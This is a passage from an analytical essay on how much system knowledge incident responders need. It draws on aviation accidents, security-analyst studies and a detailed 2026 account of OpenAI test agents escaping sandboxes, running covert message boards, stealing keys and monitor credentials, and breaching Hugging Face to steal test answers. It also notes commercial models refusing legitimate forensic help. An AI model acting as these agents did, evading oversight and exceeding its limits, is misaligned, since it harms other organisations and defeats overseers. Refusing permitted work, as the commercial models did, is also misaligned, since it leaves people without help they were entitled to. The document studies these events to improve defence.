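But the flights do show that a drill is likely to work only when responders recognise the failure as the kind it covers and act before its effects build up too far. On the flight to Jakarta, the failure eventually looked enough like a runaway stabiliser for the captain to use the switches while he could still trim by hand. The crew of Flight 610 never recognised that similarity. The Ethiopian crew used the right switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim when they did.

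### Qantas Flight 32

A crew can get through a far longer list of alarms if the aircraft stays controllable. On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore, and the debris damaged its structure and many of its systems. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* lists some of the messages that followed, and other reports put the total at more than 50. Two other engines were running in a degraded mode, two electrical systems had failed, and the hydraulics, brakes, fuel system and flight controls had faults.

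The A380's electronic monitor displays failures together with the procedures for dealing with them. The crew worked through these procedures while flying in a holding pattern east of the airport. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the second officer meanwhile walked through the cabin to look at the damage and reported a trail of fuel about half a metre wide. A crew following a drill keyed to messages on a screen can miss damage that no sensor detects.

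The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later recalled that he stopped trying to track everything that had failed and asked what still worked. Nuclear crews do something similar when they check a few safety functions instead of searching for every fault. The pilots needed enough lift, control and braking to land. They could consider each of these without understanding all the damage, but they needed to know which of the A380's systems provided them.

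*In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2013) records that the crew completed the required actions for the many failures and landed safely. No procedure covered this combination of failures, but many of the individual failures had one, and the monitor showed the crew which to use. The crew also had time, and there were five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual two. The MAX crews had far fewer warnings, but MCAS kept pushing the nose down while they tried to work out what the warnings meant.

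### United Airlines Flight 232

Sometimes there is no drill and the specialists don't have an answer either. On 19 July 1989, a disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could not move the control surfaces by hand. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had all considered a total hydraulic failure too unlikely to need a procedure, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990).

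The captain found that he could level the wings by reducing power on the left engine. Eleven minutes after the failure, the crew reached the airline's maintenance centre in San Francisco by radio, but the staff there could add nothing to the instructions the crew already had. At 3:45 p.m., 15 minutes before the aircraft hit the runway at Sioux City, the staff told the crew that engineers were assembling and listening in. Another department wanted to suggest an airport with a longer runway, but it sent the message through a dispatcher and the crew didn't get it in time to change their plans.

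More useful help came from a passenger, an off-duty instructor who trained the airline's DC-10 pilots. He volunteered and took over the throttles of the two remaining engines while the captain and first officer worked the other controls. Using more power on one side turned the aircraft, and changing the power on both sides made it climb or descend. But a change could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, and the nose kept rising and falling in a cycle of about a minute.

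The four pilots worked this out from their understanding of how aircraft fly and from what happened when they moved the throttles. The NTSB credited their teamwork to United's training in cockpit resource management, which teaches crews to use everyone and everything available to them. This general response training helped a crew whose aircraft had failed in a way nobody had prepared for. The aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived and 112 died, including one who died a month later.

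After the accident, the NTSB had DC-10 pilots fly the same failure in a simulator to find out whether crews could learn to land safely without hydraulics. The pilots could control speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but almost never all at once. The board concluded that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully on a runway and that practising the manoeuvre wouldn't have helped. The manufacturer sent DC-10 operators advice based on the tests, and the FAA required a change to the hydraulic system.

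NASA (2008) concluded from the accident that contingency plans should be based on a thorough understanding of a system's details. The DC-10's designers did know its hydraulics in detail. They kept the three systems separate and routed their pipes to reduce the risk from engine debris, but they didn't expect one engine failure to disable all three.

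## What experiments and incident records say about system knowledge

An accident investigation can show that one missing fact mattered, but not how a different crew would have performed. Finding that out would require giving the same incident to people who know the system and people who don't. No published study seems to have done this for incident response, but several have addressed part of the question. Researchers have run experiments comparing people with and without general security knowledge, interviewed analysts about what they rely on, and compared ways of training repair technicians.

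### What general security knowledge adds

The experiment closest to the question is in *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015). People with and without security knowledge monitored a simple network using a simplified intrusion detection system built for the study, a program that lists network events that might be part of an attack. Participants had to decide whether each event was malicious and whether a whole sequence of events amounted to an attack.

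In a study by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, people with security knowledge detected more malicious events than novices did and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. They could also tell different types of attack apart, which the novices couldn't. Their knowledge helped less when they judged whole sequences of events rather than single ones. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez concluded that accurate decisions also require "situated knowledge" of the specific network.

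Responders probably need system knowledge more for some alerts than for others. A thousand failed logins in a minute look suspicious on almost any network, but a large transfer at midnight followed by a login from an unfamiliar machine could be a theft, or it could be the nightly backup followed by a contractor starting work. A responder has to know the company to tell which is more likely.

However, the experiment compared people with and without security knowledge, and did not test whether knowing the network helped. The conclusion about situated knowledge is therefore an inference from the point where general knowledge stopped helping. It may have stopped helping there because judging a sequence is harder, or because the screen showed too little for anyone to do it well. Later papers sometimes describe the result more strongly. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection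 False Alarm Rate* (2023), for example, summarises it as showing that knowledge of the specific network affected accuracy more than general expertise did.

Saeed (2024), in *Comparing the influence of cybersecurity knowledge on attack detection*, reports a similar experiment with 35 students and 40 security professionals, using Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's questionnaire. The professionals were better at recognising malicious events, but the two groups' scores are hard to compare. The students worked in a university laboratory and judged ten scenarios, such as phishing and malware. The professionals worked online and judged three scenarios that were more complex, including attacks that exploited previously unknown flaws. Saeed also concludes that precise decisions require a deep understanding of the particular network, but this experiment didn't vary that understanding either.

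### What analysts know about their own networks

Field studies give more direct evidence about local knowledge, although they rely on analysts' self-reports. For *Supporting intrusion detection work practice* (2009), Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi interviewed 11 people who monitored networks for intrusions, held two group discussions with six analysts each, followed a mailing list for a year and surveyed 54 analysts. In a companion paper, *Developing expertise for network intrusion detection* (2009), they distinguish domain expertise in networking and security from situated expertise, which analysts acquire by working in a particular environment.

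All the interviewees stressed the importance of knowing their own network. One said, "I can tell if something is going on, I know the network." He knew that more than a few alerts a minute probably meant trouble on his network, while 200 a minute would be normal on others. Another had switched off many of his detection rules because they covered software his organisation didn't use.

The analysts used this knowledge mostly to dismiss false alarms. When one organisation switched on every rule in its detection software, it received 2.5 million alerts in a couple of hours. An analyst at another organisation said that, as far as he knew, none of the alerts from his two systems had ever come from a real break-in. A newcomer could look up the machine behind each alert, but at five minutes per lookup, even 38 alerts would take more than three hours.

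That many alerts are waiting for Marcus, an invented analyst whose day Goodall and colleagues assembled from real events. He immediately discards an alert about an attack on a web server because he knows the targeted machine doesn't run one. Another alert concerns the company's email server, which he helped configure. He watches its traffic for 20 minutes and sees it sending files to a machine he doesn't recognise. He phones Dave, who runs the firewall, and asks him to block the attacker. Later he asks Jane, the network operator, to unplug the server.

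Marcus knows this network well, but he doesn't know everything about it. Nobody had installed an available security patch on the email server. The server had also stopped sending copies of its logs to another machine, so he has no backup of the two hours of records the attacker erased. To assess a different alert, he has to ask another administrator which patch they applied. *I know my network*, an earlier field study by the same researchers, found that analysts collaborated a great deal, contrary to the assumption that they mostly worked alone. Even a team with detailed system knowledge therefore needs to know whom to ask about the things it doesn't know.

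Their knowledge was also hard for anyone else to use. The interviewees kept track of what was normal almost entirely in their heads, which Goodall and colleagues thought would become unworkable as networks grew. Organisations rarely kept a systematic record of what each server was for, and such records quickly went out of date. A company that relies on an analyst's memory can't use that knowledge while the analyst is asleep, and loses it if the analyst leaves.

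Researchers at IBM studied outside operators who monitored several customers' networks around the clock. The operators decided whether an alert was obviously false, obviously worth reporting, or in need of further analysis, and contacted the customer if necessary. This suggests that people who don't run a network can do the first round of sorting its alerts. The study doesn't show how many attacks they miss, or whether they could choose a countermeasure without the customer's help.

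The field study can't show how accurate the local analysts were either. One said he could reassure himself "in two seconds" that certain alerts were false, but nobody checked whether he was right. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* describes earlier research by Sawyer and Hancock, who found that people became worse at detecting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. An analyst who has never seen a real break-in on his network could easily dismiss the first one.

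### Where investigators use local knowledge

Werlinger, Muldner and colleagues (2010), in *Preparation, detection, and analysis*, looked at separate parts of an investigation. Of 39 interviews with security practitioners, they analysed the 16 that covered diagnosis during incidents. They were particularly interested in tacit knowledge, which is hard to share because people may not realise they have it or that others could use it.

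The practitioners relied on tacit knowledge of their organisation from the start. To scan a network for weaknesses, they had to know which addresses belonged to it, or they might scan another organisation's machines and appear to be preparing an attack. They also needed this knowledge to interpret the results. A scanner might rate a program as highly vulnerable even though a firewall protected its network, in which case the practitioner could deal with something more urgent first.

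They needed similar knowledge to notice an incident and estimate its severity. One of them knew that people in his organisation usually sent fewer than 50 emails a day, so a higher number was suspicious. In their summary, the researchers list tacit knowledge as a skill for assessing weaknesses, configuring tools, monitoring, handling notifications, and verifying and assessing incidents. They don't list it for the remaining task, tracking an incident to its source, for which they list recognising patterns, forming hypotheses, communicating, and combining tools in ways their makers hadn't planned.

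Many of the clues at that stage came from general experience. One practitioner suspected that an intruder was controlling a machine because its traffic looked like that of a chat service popular with hackers. Others made progress by bringing in someone new. When one organisation lost several services, two specialists inspected the hardware and found nothing wrong. A third suggested checking a small network switch as well, and the network recovered once they reset it. Someone in a different department helped another team trace a slow network to a new firewall.

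This is better evidence that an outside view helps than the Google Home failure, in which the team's familiarity with an old bug misled it. But the people who helped had some knowledge of their organisations' systems. The department that traced the slow network could see its traffic. A second opinion may help because it brings different knowledge, rather than less. To combine evidence from several sources, the practitioners also had to understand how their systems were connected, so the missing entry in the summary doesn't mean that local knowledge was useless for finding causes.

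Eight of the 16 interviewees worked at universities, and not all of them answered the same questions. Werlinger and colleagues note that they need more data before generalising. They asked what practitioners used, so the interviews don't show what would have happened without it. Still, interviewees reported using local knowledge before anyone had found the cause. A small response team may therefore need someone who knows the system to be there in the first few minutes, when an on-call specialist may not have joined yet.

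The study also suggests that written records are limited, because even an inventory that lists every server and its owner won't include facts that nobody thought worth writing down. Practitioners captured some of this knowledge in scripts, small programs that check logs or raise alerts. A script that raises an alarm when someone sends more than 50 emails a day is useful even to a responder who doesn't know why its author chose that number. But the number can be wrong after the organisation changes, and then the responder will need to know why it was chosen.

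### Theory, functional models and local knowledge

Research on equipment repair can help teams decide which kind of system knowledge to teach. In 1985, Morris and Rouse reviewed experiments on troubleshooting and concluded that teaching theory was not an effective way to produce good troubleshooters. Trainees who understood the principles behind a piece of equipment didn't necessarily know how to use them to find a fault, and they needed explicit guidance on how to search.

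*Cognitive Task Analysis and Innovation of Training* (Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo, 2000) describes a new course for naval technicians. The course taught a general method: describe the problem, list possible causes, test them, make the repair and check that it worked. The technicians applied this method to functional models of their equipment. A functional model divides a system into parts by what each part does, then divides those parts further. A technician can therefore find which large part has failed before looking inside it.

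Technicians who took this course solved about twice as many faults as those with traditional training, and took less time. The new course was also shorter. This is some of the best evidence that a modest amount of the right system knowledge can be more useful than a large amount of theory. The course taught the method and the models together, so the main comparison can't separate their effects. But technicians needed something to apply the general method to, and the researchers taught the models for that purpose.

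The credential example shows how theory, a functional model and local knowledge differ:

| Kind of knowledge | What the responder knows | What it lets her do |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A program can't log in with a key that someone has revoked | Predict that revoking the key will stop the copying |
| Functional model | Agents' records go through a forwarder to the file store, where the monitor reads them | Check that new records still reach the monitor after any change to the store |
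| Local knowledge | The forwarder uses the stolen key | Give the forwarder a new key before revoking the old one |

If the responder has only theory, she cuts off the monitor's records without noticing. She may still make that mistake with the functional model, but she can discover it in minutes by checking for new records after revoking the key.

A functional model is also easier to maintain than a complete list of local facts. The path from the agents to the monitor may stay the same for a year while keys, servers and software versions change every week. Several installations may share one model, much as one type rating covers many aircraft. Responders can also use the model to see which jobs must continue, as nuclear crews do with the safety functions they monitor.

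Faults in naval equipment, such as a broken radar, don't copy themselves to other ships or evade detection as a network intrusion can, and technicians can often test one part at a time. The experiment also measured whether technicians found the fault, but incident responders must often act before they find one. The experiment supports teaching responders how a system works as a set of functions, but it can't show how well this would help them predict how an intrusion would spread.

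### The cost of calling the wrong team

A core team with general training also has to know which specialists to call, which can be difficult in large cloud services. A customer's program may run slowly because of a fault in the program, the machine it runs on, the storage service or the network between them. Each may belong to a different team, and each team can spend time showing that its own part is healthy before passing the incident on.

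In *Scouts* (2020), Gao and colleagues found that sending incidents at Microsoft to the wrong team could make diagnosis take ten times as long. They argued that no single team or automated system could easily learn all the dependencies, so they proposed a separate program for each team, called a Scout, which uses the team's knowledge of its own components to predict whether an incident belongs to that team. They estimated that the Scout for Microsoft's physical network team could shorten the time needed to limit the harm in 65 per cent of the misrouted incidents in their data.

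A tenfold delay can change which countermeasure is best. In the credential example, capping the intruder's downloads and waiting an hour for the right engineer cost £6,000, while revoking the key without checking had an expected cost of £20,000. If the responder calls the wrong team and the answer takes ten hours, waiting costs £60,000. If the wait exceeds 200 minutes, revoking the key at the start would have been the better choice.

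A tenfold penalty for misrouting is at the bad end of the range, not typical, and a company that trains AI models may have far fewer teams than Microsoft's cloud business. But misrouting is a real drawback of relying on specialists. The core team can reduce it without understanding every component, provided that it has a functional model of the system (what each component does) and knows who owns each component and how to contact them.

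### Giving AI models the documents

Experiments with AI models can separate kinds of knowledge more cleanly than experiments with people. A researcher can run the same model on the same incident with and without a set of documents, and the first run doesn't affect the second. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, 2026), a survey of tools that could help police officers respond to cybercrime, describes one such comparison.

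The system in that comparison, AutoBnB-RAG, has several AI agents work together as an incident response team in a simulated exercise. Letting the agents search for information when they were unsure or a step failed raised the share of exercises they won by 20 to 30 percentage points, depending on how the team was organised and which documents it could search.

One set of documents contained technical material from 125 web pages, more than half of it from Wikipedia. The other contained incident reports that a language model had invented. Neither described a particular company's network. The result is evidence that looking up domain knowledge during an incident can help, but it doesn't show what a diagram or runbook (instructions for operating a particular system) would add. It also concerns AI models, which, unlike human responders, can read a long document in seconds.

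Google tested whether a model could write the final summary of a real security incident from the investigators' notes. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) gave the model notes from 50 closed cases involving phishing, malware, exposed credentials and similar problems. Security analysts then compared each summary with the one a human had written at the time.

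The analysts preferred the human summary in 61 per cent of 211 comparisons. They found that the model had left out important details in 35 per cent of cases and introduced factual errors in 42 per cent. The notes contained all the information the model needed, but it had to identify which details mattered and which early theories the investigators had later abandoned.

The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already old when the study appeared, and current models may do much better. The results for humans working with it may stay relevant longer. Kramer and colleagues had analysts write summaries of cases they hadn't seen earlier in the study, sometimes starting from the model's draft. They took a median of about three minutes per incident, including reading time. Two other analysts compared the summaries based on AI drafts with the original human ones. They preferred those based on AI drafts in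 77 per cent of comparisons and the originals in 11 per cent.

So a person who comes to an incident late can quickly produce a good account of it if the record is good, which is encouraging for teams that plan to hand incidents over to specialists or a new shift. But all 18 participants worked on Google's own detection and response team, and 12 had more than ten years' experience, so they already knew the company's tools and what its incidents usually looked like. They were also describing decisions that others had made, which is easier than deciding what to shut down.

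Sleeba C and Nath argue that existing tests of AI models in cybersecurity don't suit the first hour of an incident. They want tests that start from a confused question from someone without specialist training, such as a police officer facing a screen of encrypted files, and check whether the answer preserves the evidence. Some official guidance recommends turning a machine off to stop malicious software from spreading, while other guidance recommends disconnecting it from the network first, because its memory may contain the key that unlocks the files. A model can retrieve both instructions and still fail to identify which one fits the machine.

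### Incidents caused by an AI agent

None of these studies involved an agent that had strayed from its assigned task. An agent can act faster than most human intruders, and unlike a faulty radar, it may react to what the responders do. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) gives further reasons why ordinary incident response doesn't transfer easily to AI agents. Whether an action is harmful can depend on its purpose and context, agents keep producing new plans that can fail in new ways, and the side effects of their actions accumulate across several tools.

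One proposal is to have the agent respond to its own incidents. A developer writes a rule in ordinary language that describes what to check after the agent uses a certain tool and how to respond. In one example, the agent checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, looks for other exposed files and abandons the original task. It then writes a second rule to block similar plans in future.

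Xiao and colleagues tested this on agents that wrote code, operated computers, or acted in physical or simulated surroundings. The agents detected more than 90 per cent of incidents and repaired more than 95 per cent. Rules written by a language model worked almost as well as rules written by developers, so experts may not always need to write the detailed instructions for common failures. But the method relies on the agent to judge whether something has gone wrong and to carry out the repair, and responders can't assume that an agent will cooperate when it has deliberately evaded its controls.

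No published experiment appears to have varied how well human teams know a system when they respond to an incident caused by an AI agent. Such an experiment could be fairly simple to build. Researchers could copy a developer's sandbox, monitor and shared services, and have a program imitate an agent that steals a password and starts a process on another machine. The program would make the same opening moves for every team, whereas a real agent might vary them.

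One group of teams could have only general training, a second could also have current diagrams and runbooks, and a third could have a specialist on the phone. A fourth could be the people who normally run the system. The researchers would need to measure how quickly each team contained the agent, whether the team found the second process, and whether the monitor was still working afterwards.

The main obstacle would be finding enough teams. Suppose that 60 per cent of teams with general training contain the incident without disabling a safeguard, and 80 per cent of teams with system knowledge do. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group. With three people per team, comparing just two groups would take 480 responders. Having each team handle several different incidents would reduce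 that number, but the teams would learn about the system from one incident to the next, and the researchers would have to allow for that.

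## What responders knew and missed at OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest substitute is a real incident that responders on both sides have described in detail. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report in August that times many events to the minute, and Hugging Face published its own timeline. For each decision, one can ask what the responders knew and whether they lacked security skill, knowledge of the models or of the affected service, the authority to act, or a rule about when to escalate.

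The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents could reach Artifactory, OpenAI's shared store for software packages, and many logged in with the same credential. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

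The trouble began in May, before this test, when an agent that lacked a file during a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the package service to exchange messages. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make Artifactory contact the internet for them.

At about that time, an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The Next Web infers from this that OpenAI saw its models escaping and let the evaluation run. That goes further than OpenAI's account, which doesn't identify the team or explain what it did next. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) counts this detection as the first of several missed chances.

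### The alert on 27 June

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something on its research network was probing for open connections. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The responders had enough security skill to find the source of the alert and an unexpected channel between agents, but they may not have known how far the agents had already got. Although agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before the alert and created two accounts for themselves, OpenAI first mentions responders finding evidence of this on 5 July. The first confirmed case of agents using that access to run their own commands in Artifactory came on 29 June, more than a day after the alert.

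Stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented that, but it wouldn't necessarily have ended the problem. The two administrator accounts would still have existed, and agents in other runs could read the same message board.

OpenAI doesn't explain why its staff thought the run could continue. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report includes no reasoning from any employee. The omission matters most here. At least three explanations are plausible.

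Probing looks normal in a hacking test unless responders know which machines are part of the test and that the agents are supposed to work separately. Somebody could have written both facts down in a few lines.

The staff may instead have seen the messages but not understood why they were dangerous. In that case, knowing more about the test would have helped. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the people who built the test had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they spent reasoning. Someone who knew all this might have suspected that agents with impossible tasks were working together on the board to get around the rules.

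However, OpenAI worked out much of this only after the incident. A model specialist who joined the call on 27 June would have known that models often cheat on tests, but might not have known how this board worked or what it would lead to. The specialist could still have said that agents in separate runs should not have been communicating.

The staff may also have had no clear rule to follow. OpenAI has since promised to set triggers for escalation, including for unauthorised communication between agents, and to clarify who can pause a run. This suggests that the old rules were vague, though OpenAI doesn't say so directly. If a rule had required a pause whenever separate runs communicated, a responder could have acted without understanding the messages, much as a nuclear crew acts on its instruments without knowing the fault. Someone has to foresee the symptom to write such a rule, and an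 internal team had seen this one a month earlier.

### The rebuild on 5 and 6 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised stores of files, and add-ons that could run commands. They concluded that someone had compromised the service at administrator level, and opened a security incident.

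The responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. They also stopped giving the shared credential to new research workloads. A rebuilt Artifactory was running at 1:16 a.m. UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI reported the weakness to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, the same day.

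Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt service. That afternoon they had a new message board, where they wrote messages in the names of Artifactory folders. They no longer needed the shared credential, because Artifactory let them create folders without logging in.

Detailed knowledge of Artifactory would have helped with only one of these two failures. The agents' later escapes to the internet relied on a flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about, so no expert on the service could have warned the responders. But someone who knew how this copy of Artifactory handled requests without a login could have listed what agents could still do once the shared credential was gone. This is the clearest point in the incident where system-specific knowledge might have changed the outcome, although OpenAI doesn't identify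 it as a cause.

Closer monitoring might have worked too. At 12:56 p.m. on 6 July, nearly 12 hours after the rebuild, Artifactory rejected three attempts to use it to reach outside addresses. Anyone watching for such requests would have had a warning before the evaluations resumed. This supports the complaint by Jake Williams of IANS about the lack of extra monitoring.

OpenAI's explanation is that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Not knowing that the board existed is a different problem from not understanding why the communication mattered. Responders had discovered the board eight days earlier, and an internal team had noticed activity on it in May, so the leaders lacked information that their colleagues already had. Training in AI would not have fixed that,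 but a rule about what to pass on could have.

The significance of the messages was harder to see. The responders treated Artifactory as a system that had been attacked and repaired it, but they didn't treat the agents as intruders. OpenAI restarted the evaluations, which was similar to a security team deliberately letting a burglar back into a building two days after a break-in. A responder with ordinary training could have objected to the restart if anyone had described the agents as intruders.

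Knowing how the model had been trained would have strengthened the objection. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and the internet. When OpenAI reviewed the training records after the incident, it found that training had rewarded similar behaviour, including attempts to probe the surrounding systems. The agents were therefore likely to look for a new channel once they lost the old one, and rebuilding Artifactory couldn't change what the model had learned. But it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI could have said this on 5 July.

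OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The blog post is slightly blunter than the technical report published on the same day, using "should have" where the report says that some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response. OpenAI also notes in the report that recognising such behaviour can require experts in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. This is the closest OpenAI comes to blaming a lack of expertise, but it appears in the plan for future incidents and isn't a finding about what went wrong on 5 July.

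Nobody outside OpenAI has settled the question either. METR and Redwood Research (2026) sent three people to its offices, but they mostly studied how the models behaved between 7 and 13 July.

### Six days without an alert

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test, using several unknown flaws and credentials they found on the internet. On 13 July they also regained administrator access to OpenAI's Artifactory by stealing the key it used to sign login tokens. OpenAI's first recorded alert about any of this came six days later.

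OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning about this type of behaviour. If nobody alerted the people on call during those six days, their expertise made no difference in that period.

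On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its network. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Hugging Face had said the attacker appeared to be built on a tool for security research. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's responders had found agents from a hacking test in control of Artifactory. Somebody who knew both facts might have asked whether the two incidents were connected. OpenAI says its staff did not yet understand what the agents' internet access implied.

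The alert that led OpenAI to the truth came on 19 July and concerned the agents' activity on its own network:

| Time (UTC) | Event on 19 July |
|---|---|
| 12:03 p.m. | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory |
| 2:43 p.m. | Agents steal more credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 3:59 p.m. | Agents take control of the machine on which Artifactory runs |
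| 4:48 p.m. | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 5:37 p.m. | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first step to stop the runs, and the agents did much of their damage to OpenAI's network in that time. They also put a safeguard at risk by taking the sensor credentials, though OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials.

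OpenAI doesn't explain what took so long. Its responders connected the alert to ExploitGym only after some investigation. If that caused the delay, they needed a record of which logins belonged to which runs, which any responder could have read. Stopping the runs may also have been difficult. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt evaluations by the type of agent or task, which suggests that responders didn't have a quick way to do so. Staffing may also have contributed, since 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend. None of this is evidence that responders with more detailed knowledge would have been faster.

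The research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers with more safeguards, had both taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 19 July, agents running on a third, internal model found the stolen signing key, along with code for using it, in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read. They made themselves administrators again. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release, but its later training was different.

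Isolating the research model that had done most of the hacking wouldn't have been enough, because any agent that found the stolen key could continue where the others had left off. Deleting the rogue accounts wouldn't have been enough either, because agents could create more until someone replaced the key. Security engineers routinely replace stolen keys, so for this step the responders needed to know about the theft but didn't need special knowledge of AI.

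In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs that the models had started, disabled 311 file stores used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also searched files that the agents had kept in an outside storage account and found credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them.

According to Willison, this is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its investigation showed that an attacker had taken them. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside storage account. The two companies made the connection by comparing ordinary evidence, which takes investigative skill but little knowledge of how the models work. They might have made it on 17 July if they had exchanged technical details then, although it isn't clear how much of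 this evidence Hugging Face had found by that date.

OpenAI took longer to find every copy of the research model. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all the workloads using that family of models. Six days later, they found another version still running with little traffic. OpenAI apparently didn't have a complete list of where its own models were running. It wasn't short of experts, since the whole company was working on the response by then.

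### What Hugging Face knew about its own systems

Hugging Face's responders stopped the intrusion without access to the model, the test or the agents' reasoning. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the last recorded action came at 2:14 p.m. UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the activity before the two teams made contact.

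The responders did the standard clean-up of machines and credentials and closed the two weaknesses that had let the intruder in. They would have done the same against a human intruder. This is good evidence that a team can contain an attack by AI agents without knowing much about the agents.

The Hugging Face investigation is weak evidence that a response team can do without knowledge of the system under attack. The company's staff traced the break-in to the part of their platform that processes datasets. They compared their published software with records of what it should contain, and used network logs to rule out bulk copying from one database. Outsiders could have done all this in principle, but they would first have needed someone to tell them where to look. Hugging Face worked with outside forensic specialists, but its own staff were involved throughout, so we don't know how much slower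 outsiders would have been alone.

The staff also missed things in their own network. At 7:53 p.m. on 11 July, the agent set up a program with full access to the machine beneath it, and less than three hours later it used a single stolen credential to gain administrator access to several internal clusters. The credential belonged to a shared connector that had far more access than it should have had because of a setup error, which was years old according to noze. Perrow described this kind of hidden connection, and even the people who ran the system had apparently overlooked this one.

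Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected something suspicious, but the system didn't raise the severity as it should have, and nobody put the signals together in time. The agents obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 4:38 a.m. on Saturday 11 July, about 58 hours before their last recorded action. They carried out 7,677 of their roughly 17,600 actions that day. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. If nobody was paged over the weekend, more expertise wouldn't have shortened the delay much.

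*How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one route. Cutting off network access worked better than closing individual routes because the defenders didn't need to know them all.

The team still had to find out what the agents had taken. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. If Hugging Face had replaced only those, the other three quarters might have remained usable. Once the team worked out how the agents had encoded their data, it could recover the rest. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution, which is sensible when responders can't be sure they have found everything.

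Hugging Face used AI models to analyse the logs, and says the work took hours instead of days. The team first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. The refusals held up people who knew what they wanted to do, so a lack of expertise didn't cause the delay. Hugging Face recommends that teams choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

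Knowledge of the attacker would have been useful for one purpose, protecting the data it was after. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the company's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with that test and a related one. If Hugging Face had known this on 11 July, it could have moved or locked those datasets first. OpenAI knew which test its agents were taking but didn't yet know that they had left the test environment.

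Hugging Face could also protect only its own network. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so only OpenAI could stop them altogether. After 13 July, the agents went back to attacking OpenAI's systems.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic looked for similar incidents after OpenAI disclosed its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, the earliest from April, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

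Anthropic had told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which the outside company Irregular supplied, was connected, so Claude could reach the internet without escaping. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew about the connection until the review in July.

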